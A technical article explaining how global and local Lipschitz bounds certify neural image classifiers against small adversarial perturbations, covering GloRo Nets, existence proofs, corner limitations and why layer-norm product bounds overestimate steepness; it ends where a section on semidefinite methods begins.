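# Global and local Lipschitz bounds as measures of how tightly robust neural classifiers can be certified

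## How a Lipschitz bound certifies a prediction

A neural classifier turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast those scores can change as the input changes. Proving such a limit for a trained network makes it possible to prove that small changes to a given input leave its prediction unchanged, and this second proof is called a certificate. A single limit that covers every possible input takes little computation, but it may be much larger than how fast the scores actually change near a particular image, and an overly large limit can certify only very small changes.

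An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to see, that makes a classifier err. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) described such perturbations in deep image classifiers, and many defences followed. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, most of these defences held against the known attacks until somebody built a stronger attack or tuned an old one better. A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same under every change to the input up to a stated size, including changes that nobody has tried.

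"Size" here means the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual input values. The inputs within distance ε of an input x form the ε-ball around x. A classifier is locally robust at x for radius ε if it predicts the same class everywhere in that ball. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers often use ε = 36/255, or about 0.141, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Within that limit, an attacker could change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values in the image by about two thirds of a step each. No useful classifier is locally robust everywhere, because some inputs always lie next to a boundary between two classes.

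### The margin certificate

Over a set of inputs S, the Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest value that the ratio

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

can reach for two different points x and y in S (strictly, the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds). Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, define both versions of the constant with this one formula. If S contains all inputs, the result is the global constant. If S is the ε-ball around one input, the result is the local constant at that input. For a smooth function with a single output, the constant over a ball is simply the length of the steepest gradient inside it.

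Suppose a network predicts class A at input x, and let m(x) be the lead of A over some rival class B, that is, A's score minus B's score. The function m has a Lipschitz constant of its own, the margin Lipschitz constant for A and B. Let K be any number that is proven to be at least as large. Moving from x to another point x′ can change m by at most K times the distance travelled, so everywhere in the ε-ball

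m(x′) ≥ m(x) − εK.

If m(x) is greater than εK, the right-hand side is positive, so A scores higher than B everywhere in the ball. If the same holds for every rival class, the prediction is locally robust at x. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves the certificate in this form. The argument compares x only with points in its own ball, so K needs to hold only there, not for all inputs. A local bound is useful because it can be smaller than a global one, and a smaller K reduces the lead that a prediction needs.

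Other versions of the certificate use coarser information. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave an early one that combines the lead with a Lipschitz constant L for the network's whole vector of scores. Two scores may move in opposite directions, so their difference can change √2 times as much as the vector does. The certified radius, the largest ε that the certificate covers, is therefore the lead over the runner-up divided by √2·L. Leino and colleagues also describe a version that adds the separate constants of the two classes. It assumes that A's score falls at its maximum rate while B's rises at its maximum rate, which may not happen anywhere in the input space. The margin constant avoids that assumption by measuring the difference directly.

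The certified radius depends on the lead relative to the Lipschitz constant, so a small constant alone does not make a network robust. Dividing every score by ten divides both the constant and the leads by ten, and *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leaves the certified radius unchanged. A certificate also does not show that a prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues stress that it can guarantee a wrong prediction throughout the ball, for example when a network mistakes a cat for a dog by a wide margin.

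### The product bound

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), which presents a method for computing local bounds, notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard. Exact computation is therefore impractical for large networks, so certifiers use provable upper bounds.

The simplest one goes layer by layer. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant vector, and applies an activation function to each entry. The spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector; it equals the largest singular value of the matrix. Adding a constant moves all points together and leaves distances alone. The common activation ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases a distance, so its factor is 1. If one layer stretches distances by at most a and the next by at most b, the two together stretch them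 by at most ab. For a network with n layers this gives the product bound:

global constant ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖.

For the margin between two classes, the last factor becomes the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the final weight matrix.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* already included this layer-wise calculation. It also warned that, although a small bound guarantees that small perturbations cannot have large effects, a large bound does not show that harmful perturbations exist. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which concerns networks that encode data for transmission over noisy channels, still uses the same product. It finds each spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by WᵀW until its direction converges to the one that W stretches most.

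A certifier is sound if it never reports a non-robust prediction as robust. The product bound gives a sound certifier, provided the code does not underestimate the norms. But the bound can be extremely pessimistic, because it assumes that each layer receives the input it stretches most. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-neuron example. The first neuron computes y = ReLU(1000x) and the second computes z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is 1000 × 1000, or one million. But y is never negative, so z is zero for every x, and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

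### Four quantities in order

Nobody can usually compute the true constants of a large network, so comparisons of local and global steepness rely on numbers that lie on either side of them:

local lower bound ≤ true local constant ≤ true global constant ≤ global upper bound.

Leino and colleagues find the local lower bound by placing two points in the ε-ball around a test image and moving them by gradient steps to increase the ratio of output change to input change, pulling them back whenever they leave the ball. The local constant is at least as large as the final ratio. The middle inequality holds because every pair of points in the ball is also a pair of points in the whole input space. The last inequality holds by the definition of an upper bound, and the product bound is the usual choice. A search over the whole input space also yields a lower bound on the global constant, but that bound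 can be smaller than the local constant at a given image because the search may have missed the steepest region.

The tightness ratio is the mean local lower bound over a sample of test inputs, divided by the global upper bound. A ratio of 1 would mean the two bounds are equal. A ratio below 1 could arise because the search missed steeper slopes in the ball, because the network's slopes are gentler near the test images than elsewhere, or because the product overstates the global constant. The ratio cannot distinguish between these causes.

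Only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can certify a prediction, because the certificate has to cover the worst pair of points in the ball and a search may miss that pair. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, raised this objection to CLEVER, a score that estimates the local constant from gradients at randomly sampled points. The counterexample is an undefended network whose inputs are rounded to 255 levels per unit. Rounding leaves the network about as easy to fool as before, but its output is now flat at almost every point and jumps only at the edges between levels. The sampled gradients are all zero, so CLEVER scores the network as highly robust. Replacing each jump with a very steep, narrow ramp makes the function Lipschitz, but the samples will still almost always miss the ramps. In Goodfellow's words, "an estimate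 of a bound is not a bound." Huang and colleagues likewise object that the local slopes Leino and colleagues found by optimisation are easy to obtain but certify nothing.

For a CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues report a global upper bound of 15.8. The steepest slope they found anywhere was 11.0, and the steepest slope they found near each test image averaged 3.7. Suppose the network scores its predicted class 2.0 above every other class, and ε = 36/255.

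| Value put in for K | What the value is | Lead required (εK) | Outcome for a lead of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8 | Global upper bound | 2.23 | Fails; no certificate |
| 11.0 | Global lower bound | 1.55 | Passes, but proves nothing |
| 3.7 | Mean local lower bound | 0.52 | Passes, but proves nothing |

A lead of 2.0 is enough whenever the true constant is below 2.0/0.141, or about 14.2. The true global constant is between 11.0 and 15.8, so it could be above or below 14.2. The local constant at this image may well be smaller, as the figure of 3.7 suggests. But 3.7 is an average, the classifier may be steeper near this image than near most, and the optimiser may have missed the steepest slope in its ball. A proven local upper bound below 14.2 would be enough to certify the prediction.

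A lower bound can still show when a Lipschitz certificate is impossible. If ε times a slope found in the ball exceeds the lead, no sound upper bound on that margin's local Lipschitz constant can certify the prediction. The prediction may still be robust, since the steep slope might lead away from the class boundary, but proving it would take a different kind of argument.

### GloRo Nets and the price of a local bound

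Leino and colleagues built the certificate into the network. Their GloRo Net (short for "globally robust") has one output per class and an extra output for "cannot certify". The network adds εK to the score of every class except the predicted one, and the extra output is the largest of these sums. If it exceeds the top score, the network abstains. If the top score in the example above is 7.0, the runner-up's is 5.0, and K = 15.8 for every pair of classes, the extra output is 5.0 + 2.23 = 7.23. This exceeds 7.0, so the network abstains.

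Training needs only a small change. An image's label is usually a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for each of the others. Leino and colleagues append one more 0, so that "cannot certify" is never the right answer, and train with an ordinary classification loss. The loss then penalises an image that the network classifies correctly but with too small a lead to certify, much as it penalises a wrong answer. Because the Lipschitz bound K depends on the weights, gradient descent can reduce the loss by widening the lead or by making the network less steep. Leino and colleagues often got better results from a second loss, which scores the ordinary outputs for accuracy and adds an adjustable penalty for failing to certify.

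The weights change during training, so K must be updated at each step. Leino and colleagues run only a few power iterations each time, starting from the previous step's vector. K may then be slightly too low, which is harmless during training. Once training ends, they run the iterations to convergence and store K. Certifying an image then takes one forward pass, the same computation that produces the scores, plus a few additions and a comparison. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds with their network, compared with 5.8 seconds for BCP, an earlier method that uses local information. BCP also used about ten times as much memory per image, but the two ran in different software frameworks, so the memory figures are only roughly comparable.

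The same construction stays correct if K is a local bound, but K then differs from image to image. The certifier must compute it afresh for each input and hold a separate bound for every image in a batch, which uses memory and limits how many images it can process in parallel. For each image, the method of Huang and colleagues first works out which ReLUs stay at zero throughout the ε-ball. It then deletes the matching rows and columns from the weight matrices and runs power iteration on what remains. In one layer of their CIFAR-10 network, the iteration took 137 rounds on average to converge. Training is harder still, because the method must store a starting vector from earlier steps for every training image at every layer, instead of one vector per layer.

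### The floor and the ceiling

To compare certifiers, researchers ask what share of test inputs a network classifies both correctly and robustly at radius ε. Computing that share exactly is NP-hard as well, so they use lower and upper bounds. Verified robust accuracy (VRA) is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier verifies as robust. If the certifier is sound, VRA is a lower bound, since some robust predictions may lack a certificate. The upper bound comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the network's loss and returns it to the ε-ball whenever it leaves. PGD accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. It is an upper bound because a better attack might succeed where PGD failed. Chiron and colleagues write these bounds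 as certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack. The true robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 GloRo Net therefore lies between its VRA of 58.4% and its PGD accuracy of 69.2%.

A tighter bound at runtime can change the result only for inputs in that gap, so Huang and colleagues reduce computation by using local bounds only for those inputs. On one of their CIFAR-10 networks, the global bound already certified 51.0% of test images, and the network misclassified another 35.2% either without an attack or under one. Only the remaining 13.8% needed local bounds. With the weights fixed, even a perfect local bound could not raise that network's VRA by more than 13.8 percentage points.

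## Proofs about whether local bounds can certify more than global ones

When the weights are fixed, the exact local constant certifies every input that the exact global constant certifies, and often more. Local constants have less of an advantage when training can still change the weights, because many score functions produce the same predictions and some are much less steep than others. If training found a function that was equally steep everywhere, its global constant would certify as many inputs as its local ones. Leino and colleagues proved that such a function exists for any finite set of inputs that local constants can certify.

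### Theorem 3 and its proof

The result, Theorem 3 in their paper, concerns a classifier with two classes and a single score f(x). It predicts class 1 if the score is positive and class 0 otherwise, so the size of the score, |f(x)|, is the lead. Write K_L(x) for the local constant of f in the ε-ball around x. Let S be a finite set of inputs, and suppose that every x in S satisfies

|f(x)| > ε · K_L(x),

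which means that the local constants certify all of S. Then there is another classifier g, with global constant K_G, that makes the same predictions as f on S and satisfies

|g(x)| > ε · K_G

for every x in S.

The proof first shows that certified points of different classes lie more than 2ε apart. Suppose f assigns different classes to two points of S that are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint is then within ε of both. Because f is locally robust at both points, it must assign the midpoint to both classes, which is impossible.

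The next step is to draw a boundary between the classes. A Voronoi diagram divides the input space into cells, one for each point of S, and each cell contains the inputs that are closer to its own point than to any other. Neighbouring cells meet along flat faces, and every input on a face is equally far from the two points on either side. Keep only the faces that separate points of different classes, and call their union B. This is the decision boundary of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest point in S. Let d(x) be the distance from x to B, and define

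g(x) = d(x)/ε if the closest point of S is in class 1, and −d(x)/ε if it is in class 0.

The new score is the signed distance to the boundary, in units of ε. (If all of S is in one class there is no boundary, and a constant score will do.)

The global constant K_G of g is at most 1/ε, so ε · K_G is at most 1. If two inputs are on the same side of B, their distances to B differ by at most the distance between them, because a path from the farther input to B can go through the nearer one. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses B, so it is at least as long as the sum of their distances to B. In both cases, the scores differ by at most 1/ε times the distance between the inputs.

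It remains to show that |g| exceeds 1 at every point of S, which means that every such point is more than ε from B. Any input b on B is equally far from two points of S in different classes. These points are more than 2ε apart, so b is more than ε from each. No other point of S is closer to b, so every point of S is more than ε from B, and the global constant certifies them all. In the paper's appendix, this step has the two points only "at least ε" apart, which guarantees only that they are at least ε/2 from the boundary. The argument needs them to be more than 2ε apart, which the same appendix proves as a lemma.

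The construction extends to more than two classes. The class of the closest point in S gets the score d(x)/ε and every other class gets 0. Each margin still has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε, so the margin certificate works as before.

### An example in one dimension

Let S consist of the points 0 and 1, and let ε = 0.4. Let f(x) equal −1 up to x = 0.45 and +1 from x = 0.55, with a ramp of slope 20 in between. The ball around 0 runs from −0.4 to 0.4 and the ball around 1 runs from 0.6 to 1.4. Neither ball touches the ramp, so both local constants are 0, while the global constant is 20. Theorem 3 replaces f with g(x) = (x − 0.5)/0.4, a line of slope 2.5.

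| Score function | Constant | Lead required (ε × constant) | Lead at 0 and at 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | Local, 0 | 0 | 1 | Certifies both points |
| f | Global, 20 | 8 | 1 | Certifies neither |
| g | Global, 2.5 | 1 | 1.25 | Certifies both points |

Both functions change sign at 0.5, so they make the same prediction for every input and are equally robust, but their certificates differ. The global constant of f gives a certified radius of 1/20 = 0.05 at each point, and exact local constants raise it to 0.45, where the ball reaches the ramp. The global constant of g gives 1.25/2.5 = 0.5, which is the true distance to the boundary.

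*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) had already used the points 0 and 1 for the extreme case of a steep ramp, a classifier that switches class abruptly at the midpoint. This classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant, although its output does not change near either point.

### What the theorem leaves open

Leino and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that a local bound does not improve the best verified accuracy achievable on a given dataset. This is right if the dataset is a fixed, finite list and one may choose any classifier. On a given network, however, local bounds can still certify more. A small ReLU network can compute f exactly, and on that network the local constants certify both points while the global constant certifies neither. Somebody certifying a finished network at runtime has f, so the existence of g does not help. Leino and colleagues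 also suggest that a reasonably tight local estimate might still raise the VRA of a GloRo Net at runtime, and propose more computationally intensive certification methods as a fallback where the global bound fails.

The theorem also gives no guarantee for inputs outside S, where g follows the nearest-neighbour rule and may misclassify an input that f classifies correctly and robustly. S could be the test set, but constructing g would then require the test images and f's predictions on them.

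The existence of g also doesn't mean that training will find it. Leino and colleagues concede this, and their trained networks fall well short of equal steepness everywhere. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of classification tasks, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. It proves that the classifiers produced by any learning algorithm have an average robust accuracy below 51% over the family, even though an algorithm can reach 100% ordinary test accuracy on every task by fitting a linear classifier. The tasks are artificial, and the result applies equally to training with local and global bounds, so it doesn't favor either. But it does mean that an existence proof alone is weak evidence about the VRA a trained network will reach.

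K_G in the theorem is the true global Lipschitz constant. A certifier that uses a loose upper bound on K_G may reject predictions of g that the true constant would certify.

### The earlier case for local smoothness

Before Theorem 3, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, had argued for functions that are smooth near the data. To find out whether robustness must reduce accuracy, they first measured the distance between images of different classes, defined as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, every test image was at least 0.220 from any training image of another class, while attacks measured this way typically use a radius of 0.031. In SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the smallest distance between training images of different classes was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images, and the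 typical attack radius was also 0.031.

They then proved that if different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. Its score for each class is the distance from the input to that class, divided by r, and it predicts the class with the lowest score. At an input that belongs to class A, A's score is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the input by up to r changes each score by at most 1, so no other score can fall below A's.

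This function has Lipschitz constant 1/r over the whole input space, because the proof by Yang and colleagues uses the triangle inequality, which holds for every pair of inputs. They present the function as locally Lipschitz, with constant 1/r in a ball of radius r around each data point. Leino and colleagues cite the result as a reason to expect more from local bounds, since it shows that smoothness near the data is enough, but the same proof supports a global bound equally well.

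The experiments in the paper give some support to local smoothness but do not test it against global smoothness. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a mean local slope of 426 and an accuracy of 93.8%, which fell to 0% under attack. TRADES, a training method that penalises changes in the output within the ball, reduced the slope to 13 and raised accuracy under attack to 48.6%, but lowered ordinary accuracy to 84.5%. Yang and colleagues found the slopes by gradient search, which gives lower bounds, and used norms other than the Euclidean one. They did not report global constants for these networks.

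An existence proof over a finite set does not cover generalisation to new images, and their results also show how much this matters. The TRADES network was 42.7 percentage points more accurate under attack on its training images than on test images. Dropout, which disables random units during training, cut this gap to 26.5 points and raised test accuracy under attack to 52.3%. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods, particularly their poor generalisation. Leino and colleagues replied that globally Lipschitz functions are also a promising direction and take less computation to certify.

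### The case against global bounds

The best-known objection to global bounds is in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018), but the paper opens with a proof in favour of the global constant. If points of different classes are more than c apart, some function with global constant 2/c classifies all of them robustly at any radius below c/2. The function is +1 at each point of one class and −1 at each point of the other, and it moves linearly to 0 at a distance of c/2. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away in the Euclidean norm. A certified radius of about 2.29 is therefore possible in principle for those images, about 16 times the usual 36/255.

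Huster and colleagues warn that this function would probably generalise poorly. This is because it is 0 for any input more than c/2 from every data point, so it gives no prediction there. Theorem 3 shows that if local Lipschitz constants certify the points, the points must be far enough apart for this kind of construction to work.

Huster and colleagues object to the product bound. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each of the two layers has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. They proved that no other choice of weights or depth gives a bound below 2 when the layers are measured in the maximum norm. They add up the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the size of the slope at each end. For |x|, the slope changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4. In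 a ReLU network with product bound k, the total cannot exceed 2k, so k must be at least 2. The function sin(x) also has constant 1, but the changes in its slope add up without limit, so no ReLU network with a finite product bound can approximate it everywhere.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved a related limit for the Euclidean norm. It covers networks in which every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the activation is ReLU or any other monotonic function that acts on each entry separately and never increases a distance. If the gradient of such a network's output has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function. This matters for Theorem 3 because the signed distance to a boundary has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. A ReLU network can therefore compute that distance exactly with a product bound of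 1 only if the boundary is a single plane.

These results limit what the product bound can prove about ReLU networks, but they do not limit the networks' true Lipschitz constants. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) demonstrated this by computing exact constants for small networks trained on |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Over 20 runs, the ReLU networks had a mean global constant of 1.15 and a mean product bound of 3.12, nearly three times as large.

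One remedy is to change the activation. Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, which sorts the entries of a layer in small groups. Leino and colleagues use the version with groups of two, known as MinMax, in their GloRo Nets. In a MinMax network that computes |x|, the first layer maps x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), and sorting gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The last layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both layers now have a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is exactly 1.

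Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks with suitable limits on their layer norms can approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved the same, in the Euclidean norm, for a type of residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. This would ordinarily raise the layer's bound above 1, but their layers compute x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), which never increases distances when τ is between 0 and 2/‖W‖².

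Together with Theorem 3, this result answers part of the objection for two classes. Every point of S is more than ε from the boundary, and since S is finite, the distances all exceed ε by at least some fixed positive amount. A network that approximates the signed distance with an error smaller than that amount certifies all of S, using a global bound of 1 that can be computed layer by layer. But the proof of Murari and colleagues puts no limit on the network's depth. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) pointed out that two layers suffice to approximate functions without a Lipschitz limit, but that nobody had yet proved that any fixed depth suffices under a Lipschitz limit.

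Leino and colleagues accept that Theorem 3 does not remove the objection, and they offer a practical answer in the form of a different training loss. Huster and colleagues had penalised the layer norms directly and obtained certificates much weaker than their own theory allows. The GloRo loss instead rewards weights for which the bound is tight enough to certify robustness.

### Corners in piecewise-linear networks

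Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, strengthens Theorem 3 and then finds a limit that tighter Lipschitz bounds cannot remove. The stronger theorem takes any decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce and constructs a function that gives the predicted class a score equal to the input's distance from that boundary and every other class a score of 0. Every margin then has Lipschitz constant 1, and the certificate covers exactly the inputs that are at least ε from the boundary. Unlike g, this function keeps the original boundary, so it makes the same predictions on all inputs, seen or unseen. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) has a similar theorem for two classes, and Brau and colleagues call networks designed to have this property signed distance classifiers. With such a score, the global constant already certifies every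 robust input, so a local constant cannot certify more.

However, the networks in common use cannot compute such a score exactly. ReLU and MinMax networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and compute a linear function in each. Leino shows that the problem arises at corners of the decision boundary.

The score max(x₁, x₂) of an input (x₁, x₂) is negative when both coordinates are negative and positive in the other three quadrants, so the boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. When both coordinates are positive, the closest point on the boundary is this corner, and the inputs at distance ε from it form a quarter circle. The score has Lipschitz constant 1, so the certificate requires max(x₁, x₂) to be at least ε, and the inputs where it equals ε form two sides of a square. The input (0.8ε, 0.8ε) is inside the square but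 outside the circle, at a distance of 1.13ε from the corner, so it is robust at radius ε even though the certificate does not cover it.

A tighter bound would not help here. The gradient has length 1 on both sides of the diagonal, so every local constant equals the global constant. A two-unit MinMax network computes the function with a product bound of 1, so the tightness ratio can also reach 1. A network can therefore have no gap between its local and global bounds and still leave robust inputs uncertified.

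In two dimensions the loss is modest, since the quarter circle fills 79% of the square. Leino extends the calculation to a corner where d perpendicular planes meet. The share of the uncertified cube that is within ε of the corner falls to 52% in three dimensions and about 0.25% in ten. The farthest uncertified input is √d · ε from the boundary, or 3.2ε in ten dimensions. This thought experiment uses the simplest score with such a corner. A network with more linear pieces can do better by cutting off the corners of the square, but it can never match the circle exactly, because the score would have to rise at its full rate straight away from the corner in every direction, and each linear piece rises fastest in only one direction.

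Leino proves that exact local constants, which can differ from input to input, do not make up the difference. If all the inputs exactly ε from the boundary have the same local constant, the certificate again amounts to one threshold on the score, and the argument about the square applies. If their local constants differ, the constant must jump somewhere, because a network with finitely many pieces has finitely many slopes. Two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close, so their leads are almost equal. If ε is 0.5, both leads are about 1.0, and the local constants are 2.0 and 2.5, then the certified radii are 0.5 and 0.4, and the second input goes uncertified although it is just as far from the boundary as the first. Raising both leads enough to certify the second input would make the first input's certified radius exceed its distance from the boundary, which is impossible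 for a sound certificate.

Leino's result is compatible with Theorem 3 because Theorem 3 covers only finitely many points, each with some distance to spare, while Leino's result covers all inputs, including those that are only just robust. Its effect on a test set depends on how many images fall into the gap, which in turn depends on how many linear pieces the network can use for its corners.

Leino tested how many hidden units certification takes, using two-dimensional points placed around a right-angled boundary, some of them exactly ε from it. Two hidden units are enough to represent the boundary. A trained network with 20 hidden units had a higher VRA than the hand-built two-unit network, but it took 200 to certify nearly all the points. The smaller trained networks also learned a blunter corner than the data required. Leino suggests that in larger networks, too, a shortage of linear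 pieces may partly lower ordinary accuracy, which no certifier can recover at runtime, and partly leave robust inputs without a certificate. Leino proposes using a smooth activation function instead of adding units, because training rewards a network for rounding the score only near its training images. With added units, a test image near some other corner can therefore be robust and still fail to get a certificate.

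## Proofs about why the product of layer norms overestimates steepness

The corner problem would remain even if the product bound equalled the true Lipschitz constant. For most ReLU networks, the product bound is also well above the true constant. In *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, an earlier version of the paper with the two-neuron example, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built small networks that isolate the causes of this gap.

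Near an input x, a ReLU network with n layers acts as a single matrix:

J(x) = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁(x) … W₂ D₁(x) W₁.

Each D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is active at x (has a positive input) and a 0 for every other neuron. The global constant is the largest spectral norm of J(x) over all inputs. The product bound ignores the D matrices, as if every neuron could be active at once, and multiplies the norms of the weight matrices instead of taking the norm of their product.

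Kuang and colleagues proved that the bound is exact for a single layer consisting of almost any square weight matrix followed by its activation, because some input brings every neuron to its steepest slope at once. The bound can become loose when a second weight matrix follows the activation.

### Neurons that stay off or switch on at different times

In the example with a product bound of one million and a true constant of 0, the second neuron never activates. A certifier cannot find and delete all such neurons in a large network, because computing the exact range of every neuron's input is intractable.

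A neuron can also be inactive on every training image but activate on some other input. If the neuron computes ReLU(1000h), its Lipschitz constant is 1000, and the product bound correctly includes it. The local constants near the training images may still be tiny, and the tightness ratio would then be low even if both of its bounds were exact.

Biases, the constants that each layer adds, determine where neurons switch on. Kuang and colleagues show their effect with one-input networks of the form

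f(x) = −ReLU(x + b₁) + ReLU(x + b₂) − ReLU(x + b₃) + …

With 100 neurons, each of the two weight matrices has a spectral norm of √100, so the product bound is 100. Suppose the biases are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. As x increases, the neurons switch on one at a time with alternating signs, so the slope goes back and forth between 1 and 0. If the biases instead alternate between 1 and −1, the 50 neurons with a minus sign all switch on at x = −1. The slope is then −50 until the other 50 neurons switch on at x = 1 and cancel them. Similar sums of other activations show the same effect:

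| Activation, 100 neurons | Biases | Product bound | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, alternating signs | 1, 2, 3, … | 100 | 1 |
| ReLU, alternating signs | 1, −1, 1, −1, … | 100 | 50 |
| tanh | All 0 | 100 | 100 |
| tanh | 1, 2, 3, … | 100 | About 2 |
| Sine | All 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Sine | π, 2π, 3π, … | 100 | 0 |

The same problem affects any method that computes a bound from the weights alone, because it must return the same number for both ReLU networks. If the method is sound, that number is at least 50, even for the network whose true Lipschitz constant is 1.

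### Rescaling the weights

ReLU has the property that ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. One can therefore divide a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c, multiply its outgoing weights by c, and leave the network's output unchanged at every input. For two consecutive layers, with the factors for the hidden neurons on the diagonal of a matrix Λ,

W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b) = W₂Λ ReLU(Λ⁻¹W₁x + Λ⁻¹b).

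The product bound for the right-hand side is ‖W₂Λ‖ × ‖Λ⁻¹W₁‖. Let the first neuron have factor c and all the others factor 1. The norm of W₂Λ is at least c times the length of the first column of W₂. The norm of Λ⁻¹W₁ is at least the length of any row belonging to another neuron, and those rows do not depend on c. If that column and at least one of those rows are nonzero, the product bound therefore grows without limit as c grows, even though the function stays the same. This requires factors that differ between neurons. If every neuron in the layer has the same factor c, the first norm is multiplied by c and the second is divided by c, so the product does not change.

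In the network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), the first weight matrix is the identity, with norm 1, and the second is the row (1, 1), with norm √2. The product bound is √2 ≈ 1.41, which is also the true Lipschitz constant. Dividing the first neuron's incoming weight by 1000 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 1000 leaves the function unchanged. The first matrix still has norm 1, because the second neuron's incoming weight is still 1, but the second matrix becomes (1000, 1), which raises the product bound to about 1000.

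When its denominator is the product bound, the tightness ratio therefore depends partly on how the weights are scaled. The numerator, the mean slope that a search finds near test inputs, depends only on the function. In the small case, rescaling lowers the ratio near inputs with two positive coordinates from 1 to 0.0014. Rescaling a classifier in this way leaves its predictions, leads and PGD accuracy unchanged, but it can lower the VRA that the product bound certifies. Each pair of neurons in the MinMax networks that Leino and colleagues use can also be rescaled, because multiplying both neurons by the same positive number does not change their order. Training on the bound should limit the problem, because a better scaling lowers the GloRo loss without changing any score.

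*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) argues that a good bound should not change under rescaling. But its bound limits the effect of changes to the weights, so it cannot replace the product bound in a certificate for perturbed inputs. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) found that other bounds also depend on how a function is written. It compares several bounds on ReLU networks that approximate x² by repeating one simple function. One of the bounds is exact when that function is written one way. When it is written another way, that bound grows linearly with depth and all the others grow exponentially.

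### Layers whose strongest directions do not line up

A layer may stretch some directions much more than others. Its condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest nonzero singular value, and a layer is ill-conditioned when this number is large.

Consider two layers with no activation between them. The first stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 10 and shrinks (1, −1) to a tenth, and the second does the reverse. Together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 10 × 10 = 100. Rescaling individual neurons does not tighten the bound, because every neuron mixes the two directions equally. If both layers stretched (1, 1) by 10, the bound of 100 would be exact, so ill-conditioned layers loosen the bound only when the directions they stretch most are not aligned.

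Kuang and colleagues proved that when square layers without activations multiply to the identity, the product bound equals 1 exactly when every layer has condition number 1. One direction of the proof takes a single line. If the product of the norms is 1, then

1 ≥ ‖Wₙ‖ × ‖Wₙ₋₁ … W₁‖ = ‖Wₙ‖ × ‖Wₙ⁻¹‖,

and the right-hand side is the condition number of Wₙ, which is never below 1. The same argument then applies to the remaining layers. In this simple case, minimising the product bound while holding the function fixed recovers the true constant.

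Small overestimates at each layer multiply with depth. For randomly initialised networks with cosine and sine activations, Kuang and colleagues estimate that the product bound is too large by a factor of √2 per layer, which would compound to a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 100 layers.

### What semidefinite methods add

The product bound uses only the fact that an activation never increases the distance between two inputs. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) points out that this ignores monotonicity, the fact that ReLU never decreases when its input increases. Semidefinite methods use both facts. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced the best known of these methods, LipSDP, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*.

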